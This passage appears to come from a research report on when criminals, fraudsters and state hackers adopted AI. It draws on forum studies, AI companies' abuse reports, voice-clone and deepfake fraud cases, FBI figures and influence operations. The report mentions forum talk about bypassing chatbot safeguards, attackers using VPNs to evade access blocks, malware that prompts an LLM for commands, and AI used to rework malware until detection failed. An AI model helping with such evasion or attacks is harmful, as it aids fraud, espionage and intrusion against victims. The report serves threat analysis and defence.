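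Writing about a tool is also different from using it. A money launderer could use ChatGPT every day without writing about it, and someone who writes about it may only have read the news. The 18 and 27 months measure when a topic reached two small communities, which together produced less than 5% of the material, rather than when criminals began to exploit accounts or launder money with AI.

Other counts also show that AI was a small subject at first. The security company Sophos examined four forums in 2023 and found only about 100 posts on AI in two of them, compared with 1,000 on cryptocurrency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Hesitant About Using Generative AI*. Most of the posts about language models advertised stolen ChatGPT accounts or discussed ways around the safeguards. About a year later, Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* found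 that many criminals were still sceptical, but noted a slight shift.

Criminal forums gradually added sections for AI. Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality* reported that the English-language site Hack Forums had opened a section called "Dark AI". Exploit, a more exclusive forum, added an AI section in March 2025, when members complained that they were falling behind. This was more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

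### Why many held back

Dupont and colleagues judged that cybercriminals were still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025. Concerns about AI made up 17.6% of the themes they coded, and half of those concerns were doubts about its value. Members complained that chatbots wrote unreliable code and could not handle complex tasks. One experienced member said that good malware still required advanced technical knowledge, then wondered whether saying so was just a way to defend a threatened job.

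Criminals also had worries that ordinary businesses do not. They widely assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and one member advised others to treat every new chat as if they had been summoned to a police station. Chatbots made by other criminals were no safer, because the seller might steal the buyer's data. Running an open-weight model at home solved the privacy problem, but in 2025 members complained that these models were slow and much weaker than commercial ones. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then.

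Beginners had another reason to hold back. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* found that low-skilled members got little from coding assistants compared with ready-made scripts. Many also wanted the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. When one member posted instructions for disguising malware with a chatbot's help, another replied that such methods would make a threat analyst's job easy.

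People who could already program got more out of AI because they could divide a task into steps and spot mistakes in the answer. Even they mostly used it in place of searching for error messages and looking up syntax, and they spent some of the time they saved checking its code. The researchers found no credible account of a forum member using AI to discover a new vulnerability or make malware meaningfully better. They concluded that AI had caused little disruption up to the end of 2025, except in areas that criminals had already automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

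Safeguards seem to have contributed to the delay. From late 2024, members found it increasingly hard to bypass them, and most methods stopped working within days. Access to AI models was also easier to buy than to use well. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a busy trade in access, with buyers having to ask each other for help with basic setup.

All of this evidence comes from what people chose to write on forums. Dupont and colleagues warn that members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, and that some posters are undercover analysts. The other team answers this kind of objection by arguing that if AI had brought large gains, somebody would have started selling tools and guides based on it, as happened with earlier innovations. That argument is good for specialised criminal software but weaker for coding assistants, because anyone can subscribe to one directly, which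 leaves criminals little to sell. When members asked for certain AI-driven bots, others generally told them to use a mainstream company's product.

### What attackers actually did with AI

Records of actual use show much more activity. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, which is a much stronger sign of a real attack than developing malware.

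Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Requests for help with developing tools became 12% less common, while requests for help with finding user accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common. Requests of the second kind suggest that the attacker is already inside the system.

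This increase is weaker evidence than it looks. The score adds its parts together, so someone who builds working malware but never attacks anyone can still score highly. Anthropic says the scores do not predict whether an attack would succeed. Better detection may also explain some of the rise. Anthropic chose these 832 accounts because it had enough detail to classify them, so the percentages describe the users it caught and could analyse, and may not be representative of criminals in general.

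Prompt logs from attackers' own computers fill part of this gap. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, reported on logs that Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, collected from machines running coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Some logs came with records of what happened to the targets.

Later attacks went well beyond the experiments of December 2022 and had real victims. A French-speaking attacker with modest programming skills used AI to turn public research on a flaw called React2Shell into a system for stealing passwords and other secrets. The attacker's list contained 9,180 internet-facing computers, and the recovered files held data from 54 targets. A Spanish-speaking attacker copied an app's database with records of more than 1,300 users.

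Other cases were less impressive or less clear. A Portuguese-speaking user, who may have been a security tester authorized to do some of the work, had AI try about 1.9 million passwords without any successful logins. A Turkish-speaking attacker hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency, with up to 582 connected at once, and had AI running on several servers, but the recovered conversations did not link AI to the mining tools. An investigator who found only the servers might have counted this as an AI-assisted attack, perhaps wrongly.

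Biasini concluded that the user's existing skill largely determined what AI could achieve. Novices could produce malicious programs that technically worked but struggled to improve them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that novices had trouble getting past making the tools for an attack. So Schneier was right that AI would give unskilled people new capabilities, but by mid-2026 many of them were still stuck at the experimental stage.

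Anthropic's figures seem to contradict this, because technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (*r* = 0.28) and accounted for only about 8% of its variation. But the score depends heavily on what a user asked for and what harm might follow, and a novice can ask for something very dangerous. Skill may matter little to how dangerous a request is but a great deal to whether the result works, which Talos could often see.

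The Talos logs come only from attackers who exposed them by mistake, so they can't show what share of criminals use AI or how fast that share is growing.

### How quiet forums and busy logs fit together

The forum researchers studied whether AI had changed the criminal underground as a whole, while Anthropic and Talos studied people who were already using AI. Suppose 50,000 people take part in underground forums and 1,000 of them use AI in serious attacks. An AI company could easily find hundreds of malicious accounts even if the other 98% of forum members had not changed how they work.

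Attackers can also use AI heavily without changing their business. A malware author who finishes in a day what used to take a week may still sell the same product to the same customers. In 2026 forum members often announced that they had completed a project with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

Silence on a forum is hard to interpret. Talk about criminal chatbots declined, apparently because the products disappointed people. Talk about using AI to mass-produce web articles also declined, but the researchers suspect this was because the methods had started to work and no longer needed discussing. On Dread, AI threads in the hacking community, where the subject was common, drew about as many comments as other threads. In the stolen-card communities, where the subject was rare, they drew twice as many as other threads. Sundriyal and colleagues take this as a sign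 that AI had become ordinary for the hackers but was still a novelty for the card thieves. If so, forum members may talk less about a tool as they come to rely on it.

Timing also explains some of the difference. Dupont and colleagues' data end in July 2025, while the riskier half of Anthropic's accounts dates from roughly the autumn of 2025 onwards. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* extended its data to July 2026 and found that forum members had begun to adopt Claude for coding on a large scale in January of that year. Most used it for ordinary programming within a criminal business, and beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. The paper still found no major disruption of hacking, but using a coding assistant had become normal in many communities.

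Criminal hackers began using these tools routinely a little over three years after ChatGPT's release. But ChatGPT in 2022 could only suggest short pieces of code for the user to copy and test, while the assistants of early 2026 could write and run whole programs. Legitimate software companies adopted the improved Claude models at about the same time as the criminals. Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited preview in February 2025, and 80% of the accounts in its study used it. That share may be inflated, because long coding sessions leave the kind of detail that Anthropic needed to include an account. Even so, the delay between release and routine use was probably closer to one year than to three for the tool that these attackers relied on most.

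## How soon did fraudsters use cloned voices and fake video?

Criminal hackers experimented with ChatGPT within weeks of its release but took much longer to make practical use of it. Fraudsters, by contrast, reportedly used a cloned voice to steal money in March 2019, almost four years before a start-up made voice cloning cheap and easy. The FBI published its first annual loss figure for AI-related fraud in April 2026, seven years after that theft.

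The main early cases in which somebody lost money were these:

| When | The fraud | Sum | Evidence that AI was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Phone call in a chief executive's voice to a British energy company | €220,000 | Opinion of the insurer's fraud expert |
| January 2020 | Phone call in a company director's voice to a bank manager | $35 million | Prosecutors' request for American help |
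| September 2022 to July 2023 | Swapped faces in online loan applications, Hong Kong | HK$200,000 (about $26,000) | Police investigation with nine arrests |
| Reported March 2023 | Phone call in a son's voice to his parents, Canada | C$21,000 (about $15,400) | The family's account |
| April 2023 | Video call with a friend's face and voice, China | 4.3 million yuan (over $600,000), most of it stopped | Police statement |
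| January 2024 | Video meeting with fake colleagues at Arup, Hong Kong | HK$200 million (about $26 million) | Police investigation |
| May 2024 | Video meeting with a fake finance chief, Hong Kong | Almost HK$4 million (about $500,000) | Police investigation |

### Executives' voices

In the 2019 case, a caller who sounded like the head of the energy company's German parent asked the British executive to send money to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The executive recognised the boss's slight German accent and the melody of the voice, and paid. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the company's insurer, described the theft in The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019).

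Kirsch believed that the callers had used commercial voice-generating software. He had copied his own voice with one such product and thought the result sounded real. But the security company Bitdefender pointed out that nobody had explained why the caller couldn't have been a good impressionist. Investigators identified no suspects, so the case is a credible but unconfirmed first use.

It may not have been the earliest either. In July 2019 the BBC's *Fake voices 'help cyber-crooks steal cash'* reported that the security firm Symantec had seen three cases of "seemingly deepfaked" audio of chief executives. Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice technology claims first fraud victims* put the loss in one of them at more than a million dollars. It also noted that voice-cloning systems were freely available online. One start-up, Lyrebird, needed only a minute of speech to clone a voice. So fraudsters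 could already get the technology by 2019, and the delay after that was mostly uptake delay.

The largest theft using a cloned voice took place on 15 January 2020 but became public only in 2021. Someone imitating a company director persuaded a bank manager to approve transfers of $35 million, and emails from a supposed lawyer supported the request. AI Business' *UAE Authorities Request US Help in Tracking Down 'Deep Voice' Scammers* traces the story to a court document in which Dubai's prosecutors asked the United States for help. The location remains unclear, as *Deep Voice Facilitated $35 Million Bank Heist in 2020* (2021) describes a bank in the United Arab Emirates, while the AI Incident Database places the manager in Hong Kong.

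Outsiders first heard a cloned voice from a fraud attempt in mid-2020, when the security consultancy Nisos released a recording from an attempt that had failed. The Verge covered the recording in *This is what a deepfake voice clone used in a failed fraud attempt sounds like*.

### Calls from relatives

The start-up ElevenLabs launched a public test version of its voice generator on 23 January 2023, as Dupré reported in *Startup Shocked When 4Chan Immediately Abuses Its Voice-Cloning AI*. Anyone could sign up and copy a voice from a recording of a little over a minute. Vice found that members of the forum 4chan were posting abusive clips in celebrities' voices within six days of the launch, which was fast misuse but not fraud.

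Reports of fraud followed within weeks. In March, The Washington Post's *They thought loved ones were calling for help* (2023) reported that someone claiming to be a lawyer told Benjamin Perkin's parents that their son had killed a diplomat in a car accident. They then heard what they took to be his voice, and paid C$21,000 through a bitcoin terminal.

The article gives no date for the call and does not identify the software, and nobody established how the callers had produced the voice, so it does not show that fraudsters took less than two months to exploit the new product. Another woman in the article, Ruth Card, had told her local newspaper about a similar call in 2022, before ElevenLabs had launched any product. The evidence that her caller used AI was a bank manager's remark that another customer had received a similar call with a faked voice. Card and her husband withdrew C$3,000 but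 kept their money.

Later cases have the same weakness. *Experts warn of rise in scammers using AI to mimic voices* (Green and Weintraub, 2023) describes a call in which Jennifer DeStefano heard what sounded exactly like her daughter begging for rescue from kidnappers. The daughter was safe. ABC News called it an "alleged" AI scam, and *AI Hacking Incidents* grades it only "suspected". In *That panicked call from a loved one could be AI* (ConsumerAffairs, 2026), a California woman says she heard what she took to be her daughter crying, then spent five and a half hours trying to send money to supposed kidnappers.

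People fell for calls like these long before voice cloning, because a frightened parent may accept a stranger's sobbing as their child's. Card said of the call she received that "it didn't have to be any better than what it was". A victim's certainty that they recognized the voice is therefore weak evidence that it was cloned.

Once cloning a voice took less audio, fraudsters could imitate people with little recorded speech online, such as a victim's grandchild, as well as executives, who leave hours of it in earnings calls and conference talks. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor, told the Post that cloning a voice had needed a lot of audio only a year or two earlier, but that thirty seconds from a TikTok video was now enough.

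Fraudsters also kept calling companies. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists attempts to imitate the heads of the software company LastPass in April 2024 ("confirmed"), Ferrari in July ("suspected") and the security company Wiz in October ("strong").

### Borrowed faces

Free face-swapping software has circulated since early 2018. People initially used it mainly to make pornography of others without their consent, as Vice noted, and fraudsters took it up later.

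The earliest well-documented face-swapping fraud targeted identity checks. A Hong Kong gang began using stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for online loans in September 2022, more than four years after such software became available. Police broke up the gang in August 2023. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, called this the first detected case of AI face-swapping. The gang made only HK$200,000 in about ten months, or less than US$3,000 for each of the nine people arrested if split evenly.

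Another fraud began seven months after the loan scheme but became public earlier, because the police announced the loan scheme arrests so late. In April 2023 a man named Guo received a video call on the messaging app WeChat from someone with a friend's face and voice, and transferred 4.3 million yuan. Police in the northern city of Baotou described it in May as the largest theft of its kind in China so far, according to Yicai Global's *China Uncovers Country's Largest AI Face Swap Scam for Nearly USD610,000* (2023). Guo said he had let his guard down because he had checked both face and voice. The evidence is a police statement, and the case is graded "strong" in the ledger.

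The theft from Arup, a British engineering company, was about forty times as large. An employee in Hong Kong received an email from someone posing as the company's UK-based chief financial officer, who proposed a confidential transaction. China Daily (2024) reported that the employee had doubts, which faded after a video meeting with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. Everyone else in the meeting was fake. The employee then sent HK$200 million in 15 transfers, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

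Police concluded that the fraudsters had made the video of the meeting in advance from public video and audio of the person they imitated. Nobody in the meeting answered the employee. The fraudsters ended the call on a pretext and sent their payment instructions through a messaging app. The largest video fraud in the table therefore needed a convincing recording, a good story and five bank accounts to receive the money, but not software that could change a face during a live conversation. Its date is weak evidence of when the AI capability first became good enough.

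Fake faces and voices have also turned up in job interviews, another kind of identity check. The ledger lists as "confirmed" a January 2025 case in which the security company Vidoc interviewed deepfaked candidates. North Korean IT workers seeking remote jobs under false names are the best-known users of this approach. The FBI thinks such applicants generally want access to a company's network rather than the victim's money.

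Claims about how common these frauds are can mislead. The legislator who asked the question in Hong Kong cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in early 2024, but police had recorded three cases in total since they began counting them separately in 2023. The study may have included attempts that companies blocked, but its percentage alone would give a very different impression from the police figures.

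### Chatbots in romance and investment scams

In a typical investment scam, the fraudster spends weeks befriending someone online, shows them fake profits on a fake trading site and keeps asking for more money. Most of the work is conversation, often in a language the fraudster speaks poorly, so a chatbot that can translate and draft replies would obviously help.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes scammers using AI to write romance scam scripts and generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target, but it doesn't say when this began. The ledger's first "confirmed" case of a romance scam using ChatGPT involved a group in Cambodia and dates from February 2025, 27 months after the chatbot's release. The real delay was probably much shorter, because such cases come to light mainly when an AI company publishes what it found in its logs.

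Cases with larger losses do not necessarily have better evidence of AI use. A Hong Kong romance syndicate, listed in the ledger under October 2024, reportedly took HK$360 million, but its use of AI is only "suspected".

Scammers also had limited need for chatbots. Criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run many of the cryptocurrency investment scams aimed at Americans and force victims of human trafficking to do the work. A gang with hundreds of these workers can already hold thousands of conversations. AI could improve the workers' English or reduce the number needed, but the scams were already bringing in billions of dollars without it.

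### What the FBI's figures count

The FBI recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of $893 million. The FBI's annual report for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
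| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false family emergencies | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise means tricking a company into sending a payment to the wrong account. The FBI's category includes fake calls and video meetings, so it would cover both the 2019 theft and the Arup fraud. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints of this type in 2025, or about one in 180, were related to AI. Losses to family-emergency calls were a little over $5 million. Together, these two kinds of fraud made AI scams famous, but they account for about 4% of the recorded AI losses, while investment scams account for 71%.

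These numbers use a very loose definition of "AI related", which covers any complaint that contains a reference to AI. Somebody who lost money to a fake "AI trading robot" could therefore count even if the fraudsters used no AI. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime also adds up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, so more than a third of the complaints are missing from it.

There must also be errors in the other direction. Victims usually discover that a call was fake by reaching the real person, which doesn't show how the caller made the voice. Listening more carefully will not help much. Lyu (2025) argues in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that voice cloning has crossed an "indistinguishable threshold". Video gives victims better evidence that AI was used, since no impressionist can reproduce a friend's face, but text gives almost none.

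The FBI says investment scams of all kinds cost victims over $8 billion, and takes the gap between that and $632 million as a sign that many people don't realise AI was involved. That may well be true, but the gap could also exist because most investment scammers didn't use AI. The figures also don't measure how much AI added to the losses, because some victims would have paid anyway.

Other official sources do not supply the missing data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received more than 845,000 reports of impostor scams in 2024 but had no specific data on voice cloning, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). Hong Kong's police recorded 2,143 blackmail cases between January 2025 and May 2026 but could not say how many involved AI, because they treat AI as a tool rather than a category of crime, according to the government's *LCQ11*.

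### Why isolated cases came years earlier

Part of the gap between 2019 and 2025 comes from record-keeping. The FBI did not use the "AI related" label in 2023 or 2024, so AI fraud could have become routine in either year without appearing in its totals. When the 2019 case became public, a Europol official said it was unclear whether there had been other cases that went unreported or in which nobody noticed the AI.

 

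Hidden cases are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Hong Kong's police did keep separate figures for deepfakes. Only two of the 13,097 online frauds reported there between January and May 2024 were known deepfake cases, but those two cost HK$204 million in total, according to the South China Morning Post.

Older tricks were also cheap and worked well enough. In 2022, Americans reported about 5,100 phone scams in which the caller posed as a friend or relative, and lost about $11 million, or roughly $2,200 per scam. While cloning a voice still took a lot of audio and some effort, it could make sense for a single payment of €220,000 but made little sense for a theft of $2,200. When the price of voice cloning fell to a few dollars a month, it became worth trying for smaller thefts too.

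AI also does only part of the work in these frauds. The 2019 thieves needed a Hungarian bank account and a way to move the money on to Mexico, which a voice generator can't provide. Sundriyal and colleagues found that talk of AI on the dark-web forum Dread had barely reached the communities concerned with bank accounts and money laundering.

### Who used the time

Defenders had a clear forecast of fraud by fake video call. In the 2019 Wall Street Journal article, Irakli Beridze of a United Nations crime research institute asked readers to imagine a video call with a chief executive's voice and familiar facial expressions, and said that "you wouldn't have any doubts at all". More than four years later, the Arup employee's doubts faded during such a call.

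The companies that sold voice cloning did too little in those years to prevent abuse. It was only after people had abused its product that ElevenLabs said it was considering identity checks and manual review. It then stopped free users from creating custom voices. Two years later, in March 2025, the US organisation Consumer Reports tested six cloning products and found that four had no technical means of ensuring that the speaker had agreed to the cloning.

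China adopted rules on deepfakes in January 2023, three months before the Baotou fraud, according to Reuters' *'Deepfake' scam in China fans worries over AI-driven fraud*. The rules didn't prevent the crime, but police and a bank acted quickly and stopped about 3.37 million of the 4.3 million yuan, according to China Daily's *Police warn of AI fraud after man duped by 'friend'*. American regulators mostly reacted to events. The FTC warned consumers about cloned voices in March 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission outlawed AI voices in scam robocalls after someone imitated President Biden's voice.

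Publicity alone did not prevent similar frauds. Less than four months after the Arup case made headlines, another employee in Hong Kong joined a video meeting with a fake British finance chief and sent almost HK$4 million. Police had been demonstrating such fakes to the public and advising people to ask callers to turn their heads, which can expose flaws in the image. That test will become less useful as the software improves.

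The FTC's advice to distrust the voice and call the person back on a number you already know should stay useful for longer. It would have worked in March 2019, and it works whether the caller is a machine or a good mimic. Some companies may well have introduced such a rule after reading about the early thefts. Any it protected would have had no loss to report, so the public record probably understates how many defenders used the time to prepare.

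## How soon did state-backed groups use AI?

Most public evidence about state-backed groups' use of AI comes from AI companies' logs, because victims of espionage may never find out, whereas fraud victims notice missing money and often tell the police. Microsoft and OpenAI published the first substantial batch of evidence on 14 February 2024, when they named five government-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models. Two were Chinese, and the others were Russian, Iranian and North Korean. The disclosure came fourteen and a half months after ChatGPT's release, compared with three weeks for the criminal who posted ChatGPT-assisted code, but most of those months may have been reporting delay.

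### What the five groups wanted

Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes state-backed groups using AI mostly for routine work. Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group, asked about satellite communications and radar and wanted help with basic scripts. North Korea's Emerald Sleet used AI to look for experts on North Korea and to draft messages that were probably meant to deceive them. Iran's Crimson Sandstorm had a model write phishing emails, including one that claimed to come from an international development agency, and asked for help hiding code from security software. Charcoal Typhoon, from China, wanted translations and help with scripts. Salmon Typhoon, also from China, used the model much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, prominent people and American influence. The model refused when the group asked for code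 that looked malicious.

Microsoft and OpenAI found no significant attack that used the models they monitored. OpenAI judged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its models offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work.

Microsoft says that Salmon Typhoon was trying out language models "throughout 2023", which is its one clue about when the use began. If that includes January, the group started within about two months of ChatGPT's release, and the public heard about it roughly a year later. Reporting delay would then account for around nine-tenths of the fourteen and a half months between the release and the disclosure. But Microsoft may have meant the phrase loosely, and it gives no starting date for the other four groups, so the disclosure establishes only that all five had started by 14 February 2024.

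Other groups may have started earlier. Microsoft identified activity from infrastructure it had already linked to known attackers, and passed the information to OpenAI. This method would miss groups that Microsoft didn't know or that used infrastructure it didn't recognise. Microsoft was tracking 160 state groups at the time and called the published cases a sample.

### From experiments to routine use

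Google (2025) published a similar account of its own chatbot, Gemini, in January 2025. Groups linked to the same four countries had used it to fix code, research software flaws and develop tools. According to Google's *AI risk and resilience*, they had mostly failed to get around its safeguards or gain new offensive capabilities. So 26 months after ChatGPT's release, two sets of logs showed state hackers using AI to save time on familiar tasks.

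A year later, ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reported that state-backed groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had come to rely on language models as "essential tools" for researching and targeting victims. Google published its findings in February 2026, based on activity in the last quarter of 2025. In one case, a Chinese group used Gemini to compile information on specific people in Pakistan. Google disabled the group's accounts, but The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* notes that the group still went after similar targets there.

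This is the best public evidence of routine use by state groups, and it dates that use to about three years after ChatGPT's release. Members of criminal forums widely adopted Claude for coding at almost the same time, in January 2026. Google did not say what share of the state groups it tracks used AI, so "essential" is its own judgement.

Google's September 2026 report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, describes groups that use AI at many stages of an attack. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) covers several of them. The Chinese group Basin Castle used language models to profile important targets, translate deceptive messages, write malware and solve problems after a break-in. Another Chinese group, Ravine Castle, used Gemini throughout its attacks and for propaganda. Iran's Calanque Ion used AI to look up email addresses and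 write lures in local languages.

The five groups of 2024 would have been familiar with most of these tasks, but a single group now gave more of them to AI. One Chinese group was also experimenting with a system to automate both the break-in and the work that follows it. In 2024 Microsoft described Forest Blizzard as exploring a new technology, but in its March 2026 research it wrote about AI as "tradecraft".

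### LameHug

The clearest early case of a state group building AI into its malware also involves Forest Blizzard, better known as APT28, which Google now calls Lake Relic. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that someone posing as a ministry official had emailed malware to Ukrainian government bodies. CERT-UA named the malware LameHug and attributed it to APT28 with moderate confidence. Once on a victim's computer, LameHug used a language model to write the commands for gathering information and copying documents.

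The model was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* lists it among the models that attackers' malware used. On 12 November 2024, Alibaba released the version that LameHug used, and CERT-UA learned of the emails on 10 July 2025. The delay from open release to first known use was at most 240 days.

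That figure is an upper limit on the delay for this model, but it may not be the most useful figure for the capability, because earlier models could probably have written such simple commands. Measured from ChatGPT's release, the delay was about 31 months. So APT28 may have been slow to find a use for the capability in malware, even if it was quick to use this new model.

CERT-UA published its findings within about a week of learning of the emails, an unusually short reporting delay. The malware contained the instructions it sent to the model, so analysts did not have to guess from the style of the code whether the attackers had used AI. By November 2025, Google described malware of this general kind as "a new operational phase of AI abuse".

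### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea sends IT workers to find remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, and their wages help fund the government. American agencies warned employers about them in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. When ChatGPT came out, the workers were therefore already running a scheme in which a chatbot would be useful.

Google's January 2025 report described North Korean users drafting cover letters and researching jobs with Gemini. A month later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described accounts that had produced CVs and cover letters for invented applicants. The users also asked for excuses to give an employer for things like avoiding video calls or working odd hours. OpenAI thought this resembled North Korea's scheme to get workers hired, but could not establish the users' nationality.

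Keeping a programming job is harder than getting one, because the worker has to write code every day. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to pass technical assessments and then to do their daily programming. Some seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally without it. North Korea used to need years to train such a worker, so AI may have increased the number it can send.

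The first of these reports came 26 months after ChatGPT's release, but the workers probably started using it sooner. Other job applicants were using ChatGPT for cover letters in early 2023, and North Korean applicants had at least as much reason to.

Other North Korean groups pose as recruiters rather than applicants. Morris's *Google Discloses Gemini AI Abuse by APT Groups* describes how one of them, UNC2970, used Gemini to profile defence and cybersecurity professionals for a long-running campaign of fake job offers.

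### Propaganda

OpenAI published its first report on covert influence campaigns, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, on 30 May 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. It covered campaigns from Russia, China and Iran, and one by an Israeli company. The report found no significant growth in the campaigns' audiences as a result of OpenAI's services.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, reports that Chinese-origin accounts generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed institute in Israel with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that was favourable to Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

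OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers one campaign that did much better, a Russian operation in Latin America that the company called "Dark Clark". OpenAI rated it Category 5, the first campaign it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The scale has six categories, and Category 1 means that content stayed within one community on one platform.

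AI contributed little to that reach. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to create some fake leaked documents, but much of what their front organisation published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These details come from Antoniuk (2026), *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

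Governments adopted AI for propaganda fairly early, but it didn't give them an audience. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations, and most of the content similarly drew little or no genuine engagement. The widest reach came through state media that already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write daily scripts for a radio station that the Wagner Group had set up in 2017.

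### What each country wanted

The table compares the 2024 disclosure with cases that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published in 2026.

| Country | Uses disclosed in February 2024 | Uses reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Research on satellites and radar, basic scripts | Spying on Ukraine and drone makers, state media, a fake research centre |
| China | Research on people and agencies, translation, fixing code | Profiling targets, tracking dissidents and religious leaders, recruiting informants, influencing American debates |
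| Iran | Phishing emails, code, hiding from security software | Surveillance of Iranians, profiles of Israelis, almost 100 articles under fake bylines |
| North Korea | Finding experts, phishing messages, known software flaws | Cryptocurrency theft, profiling people for fake job offers |

Each government seems to have applied AI to what it was already doing. North Korea wanted money, Russia concentrated on Ukraine, and China and Iran put a lot of effort into watching their own citizens and critics abroad. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

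Surveillance also provides some of the best evidence of routine use. One Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI for its daily briefings. A Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which produced thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. In Syria, an operator who appeared to work for China and spoke no Arabic used Claude to write to possible informants in the local dialect and translate their replies.

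The number of published cases doesn't reliably show which country adopted AI first. In Google's January 2025 data, Iranian groups used Gemini most and Russian groups used it very little. Google suggested that the Russ groups might have been avoiding Western platforms, running models themselves or using a competitor's chatbot. A ranking based on this data would have put Russia near the bottom, six months before CERT-UA reported LameHug.

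### Money and staff

One might expect states to adopt AI sooner than criminals because states have more money and skilled people. Salmon Typhoon's early start fits this expectation. So does a campaign against about 30 targets that Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributes to a well-resourced Chinese state group.

The published cases mostly involve products that anyone could buy. The surveillance operations that Anthropic described in September 2026 used ordinary Claude models rather than its most powerful ones. In Mali, one consultant with a Claude subscription built a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia and Anthropic blocks Iran, yet users in both countries got in through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. These groups faced almost no access delay,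 so a larger budget could hardly have shortened it.

A large staff may also matter less, because AI does some of the work that used to require one. Anthropic now regards intent, rather than sophistication, as the main difference between state groups and criminals. It saw similar methods from a Russian espionage group, a criminal gang and a lone hacktivist with stolen access keys. Anthropic could compare only the attackers it caught, so better-funded groups could be doing more elsewhere.

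The known dates don't show whether criminals or state-backed groups were faster to use AI. The first criminal experiment dates from December 2022 and Salmon Typhoon's use from some point in 2023, so the gap could be a few weeks or most of a year. Researchers also find out about the two groups in different ways. Criminals show off on forums that researchers read, which makes them look early. State hackers don't, but Microsoft had followed some of them for years and could recognise their accounts, whereas it would have had no records of a new criminal.

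### Good tools and fear of exposure

States may be slower to use AI because they already have good tools and could lose a valuable operation if an AI company notices it. The low Russian use of Gemini in 2024 is consistent with this.

However, one of Russia's most capable groups used AI despite already having good tools. Anthropic described an espionage operation whose operators it linked to Midnight Blizzard, the group that the US government blames for the 2020 SolarWinds breach. They targeted more than 20 organisations and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Having good tools seems to have given the group more uses for AI. The operators already had their own malware, and used AI to check whether security products could detect it and to rebuild it until those products could not.

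Fear of exposure did not stop everyone either. Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but then told Claude their location, institution and job. A Chinese user mentioned being an information security officer for the state. Dark Clark's operators typed their progress reports into ChatGPT, which revealed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026).

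These people were caught, so they are likely to be more careless than average. An intelligence service that banned foreign chatbots in 2023 and built its own would not be among them.

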